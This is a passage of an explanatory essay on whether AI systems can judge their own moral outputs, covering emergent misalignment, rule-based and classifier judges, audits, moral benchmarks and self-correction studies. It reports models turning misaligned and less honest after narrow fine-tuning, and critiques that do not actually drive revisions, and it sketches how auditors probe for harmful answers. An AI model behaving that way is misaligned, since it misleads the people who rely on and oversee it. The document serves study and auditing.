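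Each dilemma has two possible outcomes. For each outcome, the network receives the number of people or animals of each of 23 types, such as man, doctor, criminal or cat. Each entry combines the type, how many there are, and which outcome they belong to. Two layers let the entries influence one another, and the network then outputs the probability that people would prefer one outcome to the other. The network matched people's choices in 77% of the 1.7 million dilemmas that the researchers had kept out of the training data. No network could have scored 100%, because people disagree about such cases.

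To find out what drove the choices, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how much each type of character changed the preference for a group, controlling for group size. A pregnant woman raised the preference for her group by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a girl raised it by 0.09. A criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06 and a homeless person by 0.04. The network had learned to rank whose lives count, and its creators regard this ranking partly as biases inherited from the public. They also looked for where the biases arise and found that the preference against criminals was associated mostly with the first layer and the preference for humans over animals with the second, though the evidence was correlational.

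One of their results shows why the distinction between reading and intervening matters. The researchers inferred a moral weight for each type from the network's choices, then searched the second layer for neurons that carried the weighted comparison between the two groups. They found 45 out of 256, from which they could read the result with about 95% accuracy. Switching these neurons off reduced the network's agreement with the weighted comparison only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 77.7%, so the neurons accounted for about 8% of what the network achieved beyond guessing. Most of the judgement must depend on something else, or on several parts of the network that can substitute for each other.

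This network makes moral judgements of a sort, but not about its own output. Its inputs can describe three criminals and a cat, but not a company that uses the network to decide whose emergency call to answer first, or the network's tendency to rate homeless people lower. Goel and colleagues, rather than the network, noticed this bias and suggested ways to correct it.

Asking the network to choose between following and ignoring its own recommendation would only repeat the original dilemma, because following the recommendation leads to one of the two original outcomes and ignoring it leads to the other. The researchers average the network's answers over both orders of presentation, which guarantees that the preference for A over B and the preference for B over A add up to 1. The network would therefore favor following every recommendation it had made. To assess a recommendation, it would need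 a standard other than the one that produced it, or at least some information it had not already used. A system that takes moral questions in ordinary English, as the language model Delphi did, accepts far more cases, but when it judges someone's conduct, it is still not evaluating its own judgment.

### A narrow task on top of a broad education

A bank today might fine-tune a language model instead of training a network from scratch. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples of one task. The resulting model may only rank applicants, but its weights still carry what it learned from predicting vast amounts of text, including a lot about fraud, cruelty and fairness.

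Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. This is called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. After the model was fine-tuned on risky financial data, the share of its answers judged misaligned rose from 0.0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

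The researchers had previously found a direction for honesty in the original model's activations. When they steered the fine-tuned model along it, the model's honesty score rose to between 75% and 79%, depending on the method, which was higher than before the fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell to between 21% and 24%. They conclude that the fine-tuning had not moved the honesty direction. Although the model had become less honest, it still had something that worked like a concept of honesty.

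*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also from 2026, reports stronger evidence that the fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. Narrow fine-tuning made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. The researchers identified a small group of directions in the activations, and when they repeated the fine-tuning while continually removing everything along those directions, none of the answers were misaligned. When they added the same directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, it began to give misaligned answers, and gave more of them as the directions were added more strongly. The misalignment also disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of these directions that did not overlap with the one for behaving like an assistant. This helps address the concern that removing the directions might just have disrupted the model's ordinary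 behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before the fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after it.

A network trained only on loan records would have no obvious way to generalize from bad investments to general dishonesty. In a language model, pretraining seems to have created a broad distinction between behaving well and behaving badly, and training on a narrow task can move the model from one to the other. It is less clear what kind of distinction this is. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a hidden "persona", a sort of character the model can play. Others point to the intentions that the training examples imply, or to properties of the training process. The measurements are also unreliable,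 because the amount of misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and the usual tests do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

None of these experiments shows a model judging its own output. If anything, they show that a model can have moral concepts and still behave badly, because the fine-tuned models kept giving harmful answers. But while the ranker has no moral framework to apply to its rankings, a fine-tuned language model may have the concepts needed for one. If it does, experiments would have to determine whether it uses them. A bank that fine-tunes a language model on its own discriminatory decisions would have good reason to test the model on more than lending.

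### Adding a judge

If a network cannot judge its own output, its owners can add a separate component that can. Designers have mostly built such components from explicit rules. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, proposed for military robots, sits between the software that selects an action and the weapon that would carry it out, and blocks any action that would break the encoded laws of war.

A 2016 framework by Cointe and colleagues does more than block actions. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a software agent in this framework judges what it is about to do. At the bank, it might go as follows:

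1. The agent forms beliefs about the situation and notes its goals. The woman's income covers the repayments, her score is low, and the bank wants to avoid losses.
2. It lists the possible actions, which are to approve the loan, refuse it or send the file to a person, and works out which of them serve its goals.
3. It applies its moral rules, such as "refusing people because of where their neighbours come from is unfair", to find the ethical actions.
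4. It checks which actions are right in the present situation and selects one, perhaps sending the file to a person.

A person can read every step of this process. The agent can also judge *other* agents, with full or partial information about what they know, or "blind". If the bank used it to judge the ranker, the agent would be nearly blind, even with access to every weight, because nobody can translate the ranker's activations into beliefs and goals. Yu and colleagues also note that the framework cannot measure how far an action falls short of being right.

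In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) propose putting a rule-based component around an opaque system without trying to understand the system's internal workings. The component searches an encoded set of moral and legal rules for a justification of the system's decision. They base this design on Haidt's intuition-first account of human judgement. They argue that societies manage to hold people responsible on this basis, and that a person's original motive can often be ignored if the action and the reasons given for it meet the accepted standards.

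This seems to me too generous to the machine in precisely the case that worries the regulator.

Suppose the ranker marks the woman down for her postcode, and the added component then finds that her debts are high. High debts are a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, so the refusal passes the check even though her debts played no part in it. In discrimination cases, it matters a great deal which reason caused the refusal. The component would still be useful for catching decisions that have no acceptable justification.

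The judge can also be a second trained output. In *Actionable Ethics through Neural Learning*, researchers working on digital lending use one neural network to model both the business side and the ethical side of a decision. The general idea is to train on a combined error,

total error = business error + λ · ethical error,

where λ sets how much the ethical part counts. The researchers report that this allows them to adjust the balance between the two kinds of accuracy. Long's own solution belongs here too. Despite his doubts about deep learning, he proposed putting ethical goals into the function that training minimises, preferably goals that come in degrees, as in virtue ethics or care ethics. He worried that training would find ways around a rigid rule against harming people, since chemotherapy harms patients and they need it anyway.

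A combined error makes the objective reward moral distinctions, but people have to supply the ethical labels and choose λ. If λ is small, a little extra profit will outweigh a lot of unfairness. The network also computes the new output from the same x as before, so that output cannot distinguish the honest user from the dishonest one. And unless the training also penalises the score, the network can learn to label a case "unfair" through one output without changing the score from the other. Benzmüller and Lomfeld consider a related design, in which a separate "reasoning net" produces reasons for the first network's decisions. They concede that its workings would also be hidden, but think this matters less if its reasons consistently comply with the standards.

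The most flexible judge is a language model that reviews another system's output. It could read the ranking, the applicants' files and an employee's account of the ranking's purpose, and it could flag a kind of unfairness that no rule covers. (A language model that criticises its own answer raises further problems, because it is both critic and author.) The reviewer has some information about the circumstances, which the ranker never had, but only through somebody's description. It is also another opaque network. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes disagreement between judges, and the judges in such studies are usually language models. If the verdict on an identical answer depends on which model reviews it, the bank makes a moral decision when it chooses a reviewer.

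### "Do no harm" and the classifier behind it

Rules look like the transparent alternative, and some of them are. The bank's filter, for example, only has to count applicants. But a rule such as "do no harm" can't be applied until something determines what is harmful, and in practice that is usually a classifier, a network trained on examples that people have labelled. The rule then amounts to

block the output if H(x, y, c) > t,

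where H is the classifier's estimate of harm and t is a threshold. Anyone can understand the line, but almost all the difficulty is in H.

The rule can be no more reliable than the classifier. If 20 out of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the classifier recognises 90% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the rule will block 18 harmful outputs and 49 harmless ones, and let two harmful ones through. Nearly three quarters of the blocked outputs are harmless, even though the rule works exactly as written. Arkin's governor has the same weakness, because a rule against attacking civilians is only as reliable as whatever identifies civilians in the camera image.

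Training the classifier also involves settling some moral questions, such as whether refusing someone a loan harms her, and whether the answer changes if she could not have repaid it and would have lost her house. The people who labelled the examples had to answer such questions, and their answers are now in the weights of H. If a bank's directors approve the words "do no harm", they know very little about what they have approved until they see how the labellers applied those words.

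Defenders of rules can reply that the arrangement at least makes errors easier to locate. Suppose a discriminatory ranking gets through, and the log records a threshold of 0.7 and a classifier estimate of 0.2. The regulator can see that the rule worked as written and that the estimate was wrong. She can collect similar cases, check whether the classifier underestimates harm to people from certain districts, and have the bank retrain or replace that component alone. If the estimate had been 0.65, she might have questioned the threshold instead. When a single network does everything, she cannot tell from a bad ranking which part of it failed.

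This advantage is probably the best argument for keeping explicit rules around a network, even when the rules depend on one. But someone has to notice the bad ranking first, because the log records an undetected harm as an ordinary success. And once the regulator has traced the error to H, she knows that the estimate was too low but not why. To find out, she has to look inside a trained network again, although this one has a narrower job and she can test it against examples of harm that people have already agreed on.

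## Can good answers alone show that a model reasons morally?

Few people who assess an AI system can look inside it. The developer usually lets them send inputs and read the outputs, and judging the system from those is called an output-only audit. Such an audit can establish that a model gives good answers to the questions it was asked. Whether it can also establish that the model answers for moral reasons depends on what else could have produced the same answers.

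### Two models that always agree

Suppose a bank has two loan models. Model A approves anyone who earns more than £40,000 and refuses everyone else. Model B approves anyone from the hill district and refuses anyone from the river district. In the bank's records, everybody from the hill district earned more than £40,000 and nobody from the river district did, so the two models agree on every past applicant. If the regulator tests them on these records, any marking scheme based only on their answers will give both models the same mark.

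Then a nurse who earns £55,000 moves to the river district and applies for a loan. Model A approves her and model B refuses. She is the first applicant whose income and postcode point to different decisions, so nobody could tell from the earlier decisions that the models were different.

The regulator can invent an applicant with a high income and a river postcode instead of waiting for the nurse to apply, and one such applicant is enough to tell the models apart. But she first has to suspect that the postcode matters. That is manageable for a model with a dozen inputs. A language model accepts any text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The property that stands in for a moral consideration could be the tone of the request, its length, a familiar phrase or a combination that nobody has a name for.

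Testing more cases at random helps less than one might expect. If a model fails each case independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 passes in a row, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If it were any higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. This is reassuring for a small pilot, but a model that handles ten million requests a year could stay below that rate and still fail almost 10,000 times.

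The bound also covers only cases that arise in the same way as the tested ones. If one in 20,000 new applicants resembles the nurse, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 14% chance of including such a person, so model B will usually pass without a failure. The regulator's conclusion would be correct at that point, because model B wrongly refuses only 0.005% of these applicants. It stops being correct when a new railway line brings well-paid commuters to the river district, because more applicants then resemble the nurse.

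### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot identify it more often than they would by guessing. People who disagree about moral theory can still run this test, since nobody has to say which answers are right.

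The test's inventors saw some of its problems. It rewards machines that talk well, and an interrogator might recognise a machine because it behaves *better* than people do. The inventors therefore considered a comparative version, in which interrogators read descriptions of what a person and a machine did and say which acted less morally. The machine passes if the interrogators do not choose it more often than the person.

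Neither version addresses the possibility that Vijayaraghavan and Badea raised, that a model has memorised its verdicts. A machine that looked up each question in a table of ethicists' answers would not weigh any moral considerations, yet it would sound like an ethicist as long as the questions were similar to those in the table.

A long enough conversation would expose a machine that looks up its answers in a literal table, because no table could cover every follow-up question. A language model is harder to catch because it can adapt and combine what it has absorbed from many texts, and no one knows how far an interrogator's questions must depart from those texts to expose it. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, today's models have already absorbed the moral test questions that human experts have devised, along with the published commentary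 on the answers.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of the test in 2024 and described it in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. The language model failed because people could tell which passages it had written, but they also thought its passages were better than the human ones, especially about acts that directly harmed somebody. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model may have given more impartial and nuanced justifications, and that the task may have been too simple, since they did not compare the model with people trained in ethics. So a machine can fail the Moral Turing Test for reasons unrelated to moral reasoning, and it can pass by using a memorised table.

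### Delphi

The best-known attempt to train a model directly on moral verdicts was Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. They started with an 11-billion-weight language model specialised in common-sense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that crowdworkers made about everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). Users typed in a situation, and Delphi returned a short verdict.

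Delphi handled small changes in wording surprisingly well. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It correctly judged 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples it had not seen. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time that had not been trained on the Norm Bank, scored 60.2%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was also biased and inconsistent.

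"Correct" here means that Delphi's answer matched the crowdworkers'. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the 92.8% applies to situations like those in the collection, much as the regulator's 0.1% applies to applicants like those she tested. The score doesn't show whether Delphi had learned any principle that connects the three bear examples.

For their 2022 paper *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Kathleen Fraser and colleagues looked for such principles by giving Delphi standard questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook. Despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the principles associated with the demographic groups of the crowdworkers who had supplied the labels. The same pattern would appear whether a model reasoned from those principles or had only become good at predicting crowdworkers' answers.

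Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the whole idea of automating moral judgement in this way. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, cites them for the objection that crowdworkers do not represent the people such a system affects, which would make their judgements an illegitimate standard. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say about a situation. That describes the training fairly, but a user who asks a question and reads "It's wrong" has received a moral verdict that doesn't mention crowdworkers.

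### From performance to competence

Research has since moved towards distinguishing moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues from several universities set out a roadmap for testing competence. They worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) call this the facsimile problem, after the roadmap, in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*.

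Like the test with the flood-prone postcode, the roadmap's tests change one detail of a scenario at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but much less so if the lie protects a surprise party, and a competent model's answer has to reflect that. The answer should not depend on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues also want testers to use scenarios too strange to have appeared in any model's training data, and to repeat each one in different formats. In one case they cite, models gave directly opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to pick from a list or write a brief reply. According to UAB Reporter, co-author Joshua May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

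Existing tests rarely do any of this. In a survey for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Snoswell and colleagues examined 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Three quarters compared the model's judgements with reference answers, and 41% checked whether it judged similar cases consistently. Almost all the papers used short scenarios with irrelevant details already removed. Snoswell and colleagues liken this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the remaining 1%. Only three papers tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information, an ability that could have helped the toxicity predictor.

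About half of the papers asked for justifications, and 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the verdict was really based on the justification. For a moral audit, this is the largest gap in the survey, because it is the difference between model A and model B. According to the survey, a model's grasp of moral concepts also does not predict whether it behaves accordingly. All but eight papers used problems that a human would face, so they provide little evidence of how a model would judge its own conduct.

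In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) break moral competence into five parts that testers can score separately: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when information is missing. This makes it easier to see where an answer goes wrong, but the scores still come from what the model writes.

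### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it has to act itself, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion describes one thing that good reasoning about the case should include or avoid, with a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second language model checks the first one's chain of thought against each criterion.

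On average, the 14 models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about logically weighing one consideration against another. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5%, but the figures for the individual models average 47.9%.) The scores barely correlated with results on mathematics, coding or general reasoning. Models told which moral theory to use did best with Kantian ethics and utilitarianism and worst with contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would accept.

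However, in three model families the smallest model scored highest. The researchers suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning implicitly, while smaller ones write out more steps and so meet more criteria. If so, the score partly measures how much a model writes down. When expert philosophers wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, their answers averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

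Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that *MoReBench* underestimates the models. *MoReBench* scores models' essays against checklists written by philosophers, so Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists, as the philosophers had. The checklists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed, although the same models' essays had scored only 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke *MoReBench*'s own rule about generality. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

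This is a good argument against reading a low score as incompetence, but less convincing evidence that the models reason well. Four much smaller models, one with only about three billion weights, produced checklists that covered 81% to 86% of the philosophers' points, nearly as much as the leading models did. Listing the considerations that usually come up in a dilemma may require little more than having read about many dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar distinguish the knowledge shown in a checklist from the ability to organise it into a sound answer, and they leave open the philosophical question of how performance relates to genuine competence.

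A chain of thought is also an output. It gives an auditor more text to examine than the verdict alone, but the auditor still has to find out whether the reasoning in it produced the verdict.

### What consistency can rule out

Some recent tests check only whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, not whether they are right. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, a support agent can sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who earlier declined it because of her budget. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact the same. They also raised the stakes in five steps, increasing the upgrade's price from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension.

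A model could pass whichever choice it made, as long as rewording did not change its behaviour and higher stakes moved it consistently in one direction. It also could not choose as if by coin toss, and it had to take the option that everyone involved preferred when there was one. None of the nine models met these conditions in all three jobs, after 10,500 trials each. In the worst case, a model took an action almost always under one wording and almost never under another, a difference of 99 percentage points.

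Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested a different kind of consistency. They gave five models pairs of wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act that causes physical harm, and asked which was worse. If a model treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it should treat A as worse than C. Otherwise its choices fit no ranking, and it cannot have been weighing the wrongs on a single scale. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the models' preferences fitted a ranking in the weak sense that they leaned towards the higher-ranked wrong in every pair. Only eight sets fitted when the researchers required at least 90% agreement on every pair.

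Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets, four of the five models appeared to have a sensible moral hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. The averaging produced these rankings, which matched none of the individual sets. A benchmark that averages answers before checking their consistency could therefore report a moral outlook that the model never shows in any single set.

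Neither study establishes what models can do at their best. Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the first token, before the model had any chance to reason, and they point out that people's moral choices also shift with order and framing. But these tests do show that output-only audits are good at ruling out explanations for a model's answers. If a change of wording reverses the decision about the pensioner, the decision depended on something other than her situation. A decision that stays the same across all five wordings may have depended on her situation or on something else the wordings had in common. Wasson and colleagues likewise say that passing their own test is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of moral competence.

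### Does a moral answer need a moral reason?

Writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that the right outputs are not enough. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins the army when his country fights a just war against a state where most people are of that ethnicity. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, but never for moral reasons. They think there is something wrong with sending him to fight, and they see the same problem with a weapon that always chooses correctly, because a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all. In their view, acting for moral reasons requires beliefs and desires, or at least the capacity to take a fact *as* a reason.

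Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, takes the other side. He assumes that language models have no moral understanding, and asks only whether a system's behaviour reliably approximates that of a human moral agent. He regards the demand for full transparency as a category error, because a model's processing is spread over billions of weights and nobody could find coherent reasons there. He instead proposes ten functional criteria, including sensitivity to context, openness to correction and "partial transparency", and illustrates them with a self-driving public bus. The system should be able to explain its decisions, but Brophy accepts explanations composed afterwards if people can follow them and they appeal to acceptable norms.

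Purves and his co-authors set a standard that a regulator can't apply, because no agreed test shows whether a machine has beliefs. A bank's customers need protection in the meantime. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a strong sense of moral competence, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, from the narrower capacity to identify and evaluate moral considerations. Current models lack the strong kind. The fourth grade of moral self-evaluation requires only that morally relevant facts make the difference to what the system does.

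Brophy is right that society cannot wait for machines with moral understanding, but his own standard requires them to behave well reliably. Models A and B behaved equally well on every past applicant, but only one of them was going to treat the nurse properly. Someone who cares only about outcomes still needs to know which model the bank is using. May and his co-authors similarly write that moral competence is probably the best evidence for reliable performance at scale. Explanations composed afterwards, like those from the added rule-based component, don't help because they can cite debts that played no part in the refusal. Whether anyone can find reasons among billions of weights is an empirical question, which some researchers are now investigating by combining consistency tests with measurements of activations.

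### Benchmarks and moral truth

A benchmark with an answer key treats some moral answers as correct. For torture or fraud, few people will mind. Snoswell and colleagues argue that on most complicated moral questions, reasonable people disagree, so there is no ground truth for a model to match. Taking a vote among the labellers doesn't produce one either. Suppose that three labellers rank a lie, a broken promise and a theft, from worst to least bad:

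- Labeller 1: lie, promise, theft
- Labeller 2: promise, theft, lie
- Labeller 3: theft, lie, promise

The labellers vote two to one that the lie is worse than the broken promise, that the broken promise is worse than the theft, and that the theft is worse than the lie. Each labeller's own ranking is consistent, but the majority's ranking is circular. A model that learned the majority view would score 100% against this answer key but fail Wasson and colleagues' test.

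Snoswell and colleagues would replace the answer key with a standard of reasonableness. A reasonable system reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This suits societies where people disagree, although someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends. Haas and colleagues suggest that different cultures may need separate evaluations. Consistency tests avoid most of this problem, but a bank that refused everyone from the river district would pass them.

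### What wider access adds

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. They distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the regulator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Invent a well-paid applicant from the river district and see who refuses her |
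| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer | See whether the refusal was a close call |
| White-box | Weights and activations, with freedom to change them | Calculate how the score responds to the postcode, or alter part of the model and test it again |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Discover that income and postcode always went together in the records |

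Some output tests already depend on the second level. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly, whereas an auditor with black-box access would have to ask each question many times to estimate it. White-box access also makes it easier to find bad behaviour. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model most strongly towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. She can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether a little training brings back behaviour that the developer suppressed.

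Developers worry that auditors will leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without handing over the weights. Even with white-box access, auditors have to interpret the numbers inside the model, and an internal audit has to meet requirements of its own. For the two loan models, the easiest help comes from outside the model, in the training records. They show no one in the river district earning more than £40,000, so the regulator knows to invent an applicant from that district who earns more.

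## When a language model criticises its own answer, do its stated reasons decide the result?

If the bank uses a language model, the regulator can also examine the model's criticism of its own answers. An employee could tell the model to check its ranked list for unfairness, and it would return a written criticism and a new list. If the criticism produced the new list, the regulator could learn the model's moral reasons by reading the criticism. The studies so far suggest that most of the change in the answer comes from the instruction to review, while the written reasons matter on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

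### One model in two roles

The full procedure has four steps:

1. First answer: the employee supplies the applicants' files, and the model writes a ranking.
2. Instruction: the employee asks the model to review the ranking against a principle, such as that nobody should rank lower because of ethnic origin.
3. Critique: the model writes that the woman from the minority district is far below a man with the same income and debts.
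4. Revision: the model writes a new ranking.

If x stands for the files, p for the principle and k for the critique, the model computes

y₀ = f(x), k = f(x, y₀, p), y₁ = f(x, y₀, p, k).

The function f is the same network with the same weights each time. The critique is part of the input for the new list y₁, so it can affect the result. But the input also contains the files, the first list and the principle, and these may be enough to produce y₁ without the critique. The model might have moved the woman up the list whatever the critique said.

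The regulator can test this by changing only the critique, k. She could delete it or replace it with a complaint about the applicants' ages. If the model still writes the same new list, its stated reasons did not decide the result.

### From prompts to training

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that invite stereotyped answers and added a sentence asking them to avoid bias. In one version, the model also had to think about how to avoid bias before it answered. The instruction came with the question, so there was no first answer to correct. "Self-correction" here meant giving a less biased answer than the model would have given without the instruction.

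Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, describe how estimates of the model size needed for moral self-correction have changed. In 2021, researchers failed to correct the biases of a small model, RoBERTa-large, by giving it instructions in ordinary language. Others found that models with more than a billion weights could diagnose bias in their own text. Ganguli and colleagues put the threshold for moral self-correction at 22 billion weights and found that the ability also depended on how much training a model had received. Later models with fewer than three billion weights have corrected themselves on simple tasks.

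Anthropic had already used self-critique for training in Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in December 2022. In this method, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices supply the reward for further training. The finished model should give the better answer without a visible critique.

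Bai and colleagues also asked models to revise their answers without critiquing them first. Including the critique made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. They found that some critiques from their largest model, which had 52 billion weights, were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. A regulator who read only the critiques would have had a poor idea of why the answers improved.

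OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues described in December 2024, trains a model to reason about a safety policy in its chain of thought. The developers show the model the policy and collect examples in which it reasons about the relevant passages before it answers. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy. In a later stage, a second model that has the policy scores the answers without seeing the reasoning. If it saw the reasoning, training would reward reasoning that the scorer rates highly, whether or not that reasoning led to the answer.

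The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is long and mostly explains why the company wants certain behaviour. Anthropic has Claude use it to write training conversations and rank possible answers. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of a model Anthropic described in April 2026, lists fine-tuning aligned with the constitution as part of that model's training.

Training a model on principles can improve its behaviour, but it also makes the principles less informative when the model cites them. Suppose a model mentions fairness in 99% of the rankings that fairness affected and in 98% of those it did not. The regulator learns almost nothing from a mention about whether fairness affected the result. She would learn more from an unprompted mention if the developers had never trained the model to talk about fairness.

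### What the instruction changes inside the model

Three studies have examined the activations of models that correct themselves. In the 2024 study, Liu and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-weight model that had received no safety training. They tested it for gender bias, stereotypes and toxic language. In the stereotype test, the context never gives enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is always "unknown". In the toxicity test, the model continues the beginning of a sentence.

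The instruction to avoid bias or toxicity improved the results in all three. On the multiple-choice questions, all the improvement came in the first round, while the text continuations kept getting less toxic over several rounds. The researchers also measured how closely the activations resembled biased or toxic text, on a scale from 0 to 2. The instruction made no clear difference in the early layers. In the toxicity test, a gap appeared at layer 23, but even there the best value was about 0.98 and the worst 1.03.

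The instruction mainly changed the attention heads, which carry information between tokens. It had little effect on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which some researchers think store the model's knowledge. On the multiple-choice tasks, these layers even moved slightly in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed that moral self-correction is "superficial", because the model finds a shortcut to a better answer while the immoral content remains in its activations.

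A small change on a probe's scale can have a large effect on the output, and here the output did change. A model rewriting a toxic sentence also has that sentence in its input, so some trace of it would remain even if the correction were thorough. The hypothesis is more convincing as a warning that the model still tends to produce toxic text.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, took up the question of why such a shallow process works so reliably. They repeated the instruction for five or ten rounds on six tasks, using a version of Zephyr 7B for text and GPT-4 for tasks with images. Performance improved and then levelled off, in the toxicity task after six rounds on average. Their explanation is that the instruction activates a moral concept in the model, which makes it less uncertain about what to write. In a simplified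 form, with c for the concept,

p(y | x) = p(y | moral, x) · p(moral | x) + p(y | immoral, x) · p(immoral | x).

Suppose the model writes an inoffensive continuation 95% of the time when the moral concept is active and 30% of the time when the immoral one is. If both concepts are equally likely, 62.5% of its continuations will be inoffensive. If the instruction raises the probability of the moral concept to 90%, the figure rises to 88.5%. Repeating the instruction then adds little, because the moral concept is already active 90% of the time. In this example, the model can improve its answer without finding out what was wrong with the first one.

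The researchers also inserted instructions to be immoral into rounds 2, 5 and 8. The activations immediately became much more toxic, even after several rounds of moral instructions. The researchers call the concepts "irreversible", although a single sentence can reverse them. If the model had worked out that its first answer was wrong, one would expect some resistance to the immoral instructions.

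Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both directions systematically in six models with between 2.6 and about 7 billion weights. They asked each model to revise sentence completions to be less toxic or more toxic, and to revise a character's action so that it observed or violated a social norm. Separate classifiers scored 500 test items for each task, from 0 to 1. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

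| Instruction | Measure | First answer | After one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful and non-toxic | Toxicity | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Be toxic and offensive | Toxicity | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Observe the social norm | Moral score | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Violate the social norm | Moral score | 0.88 | 0.09 |

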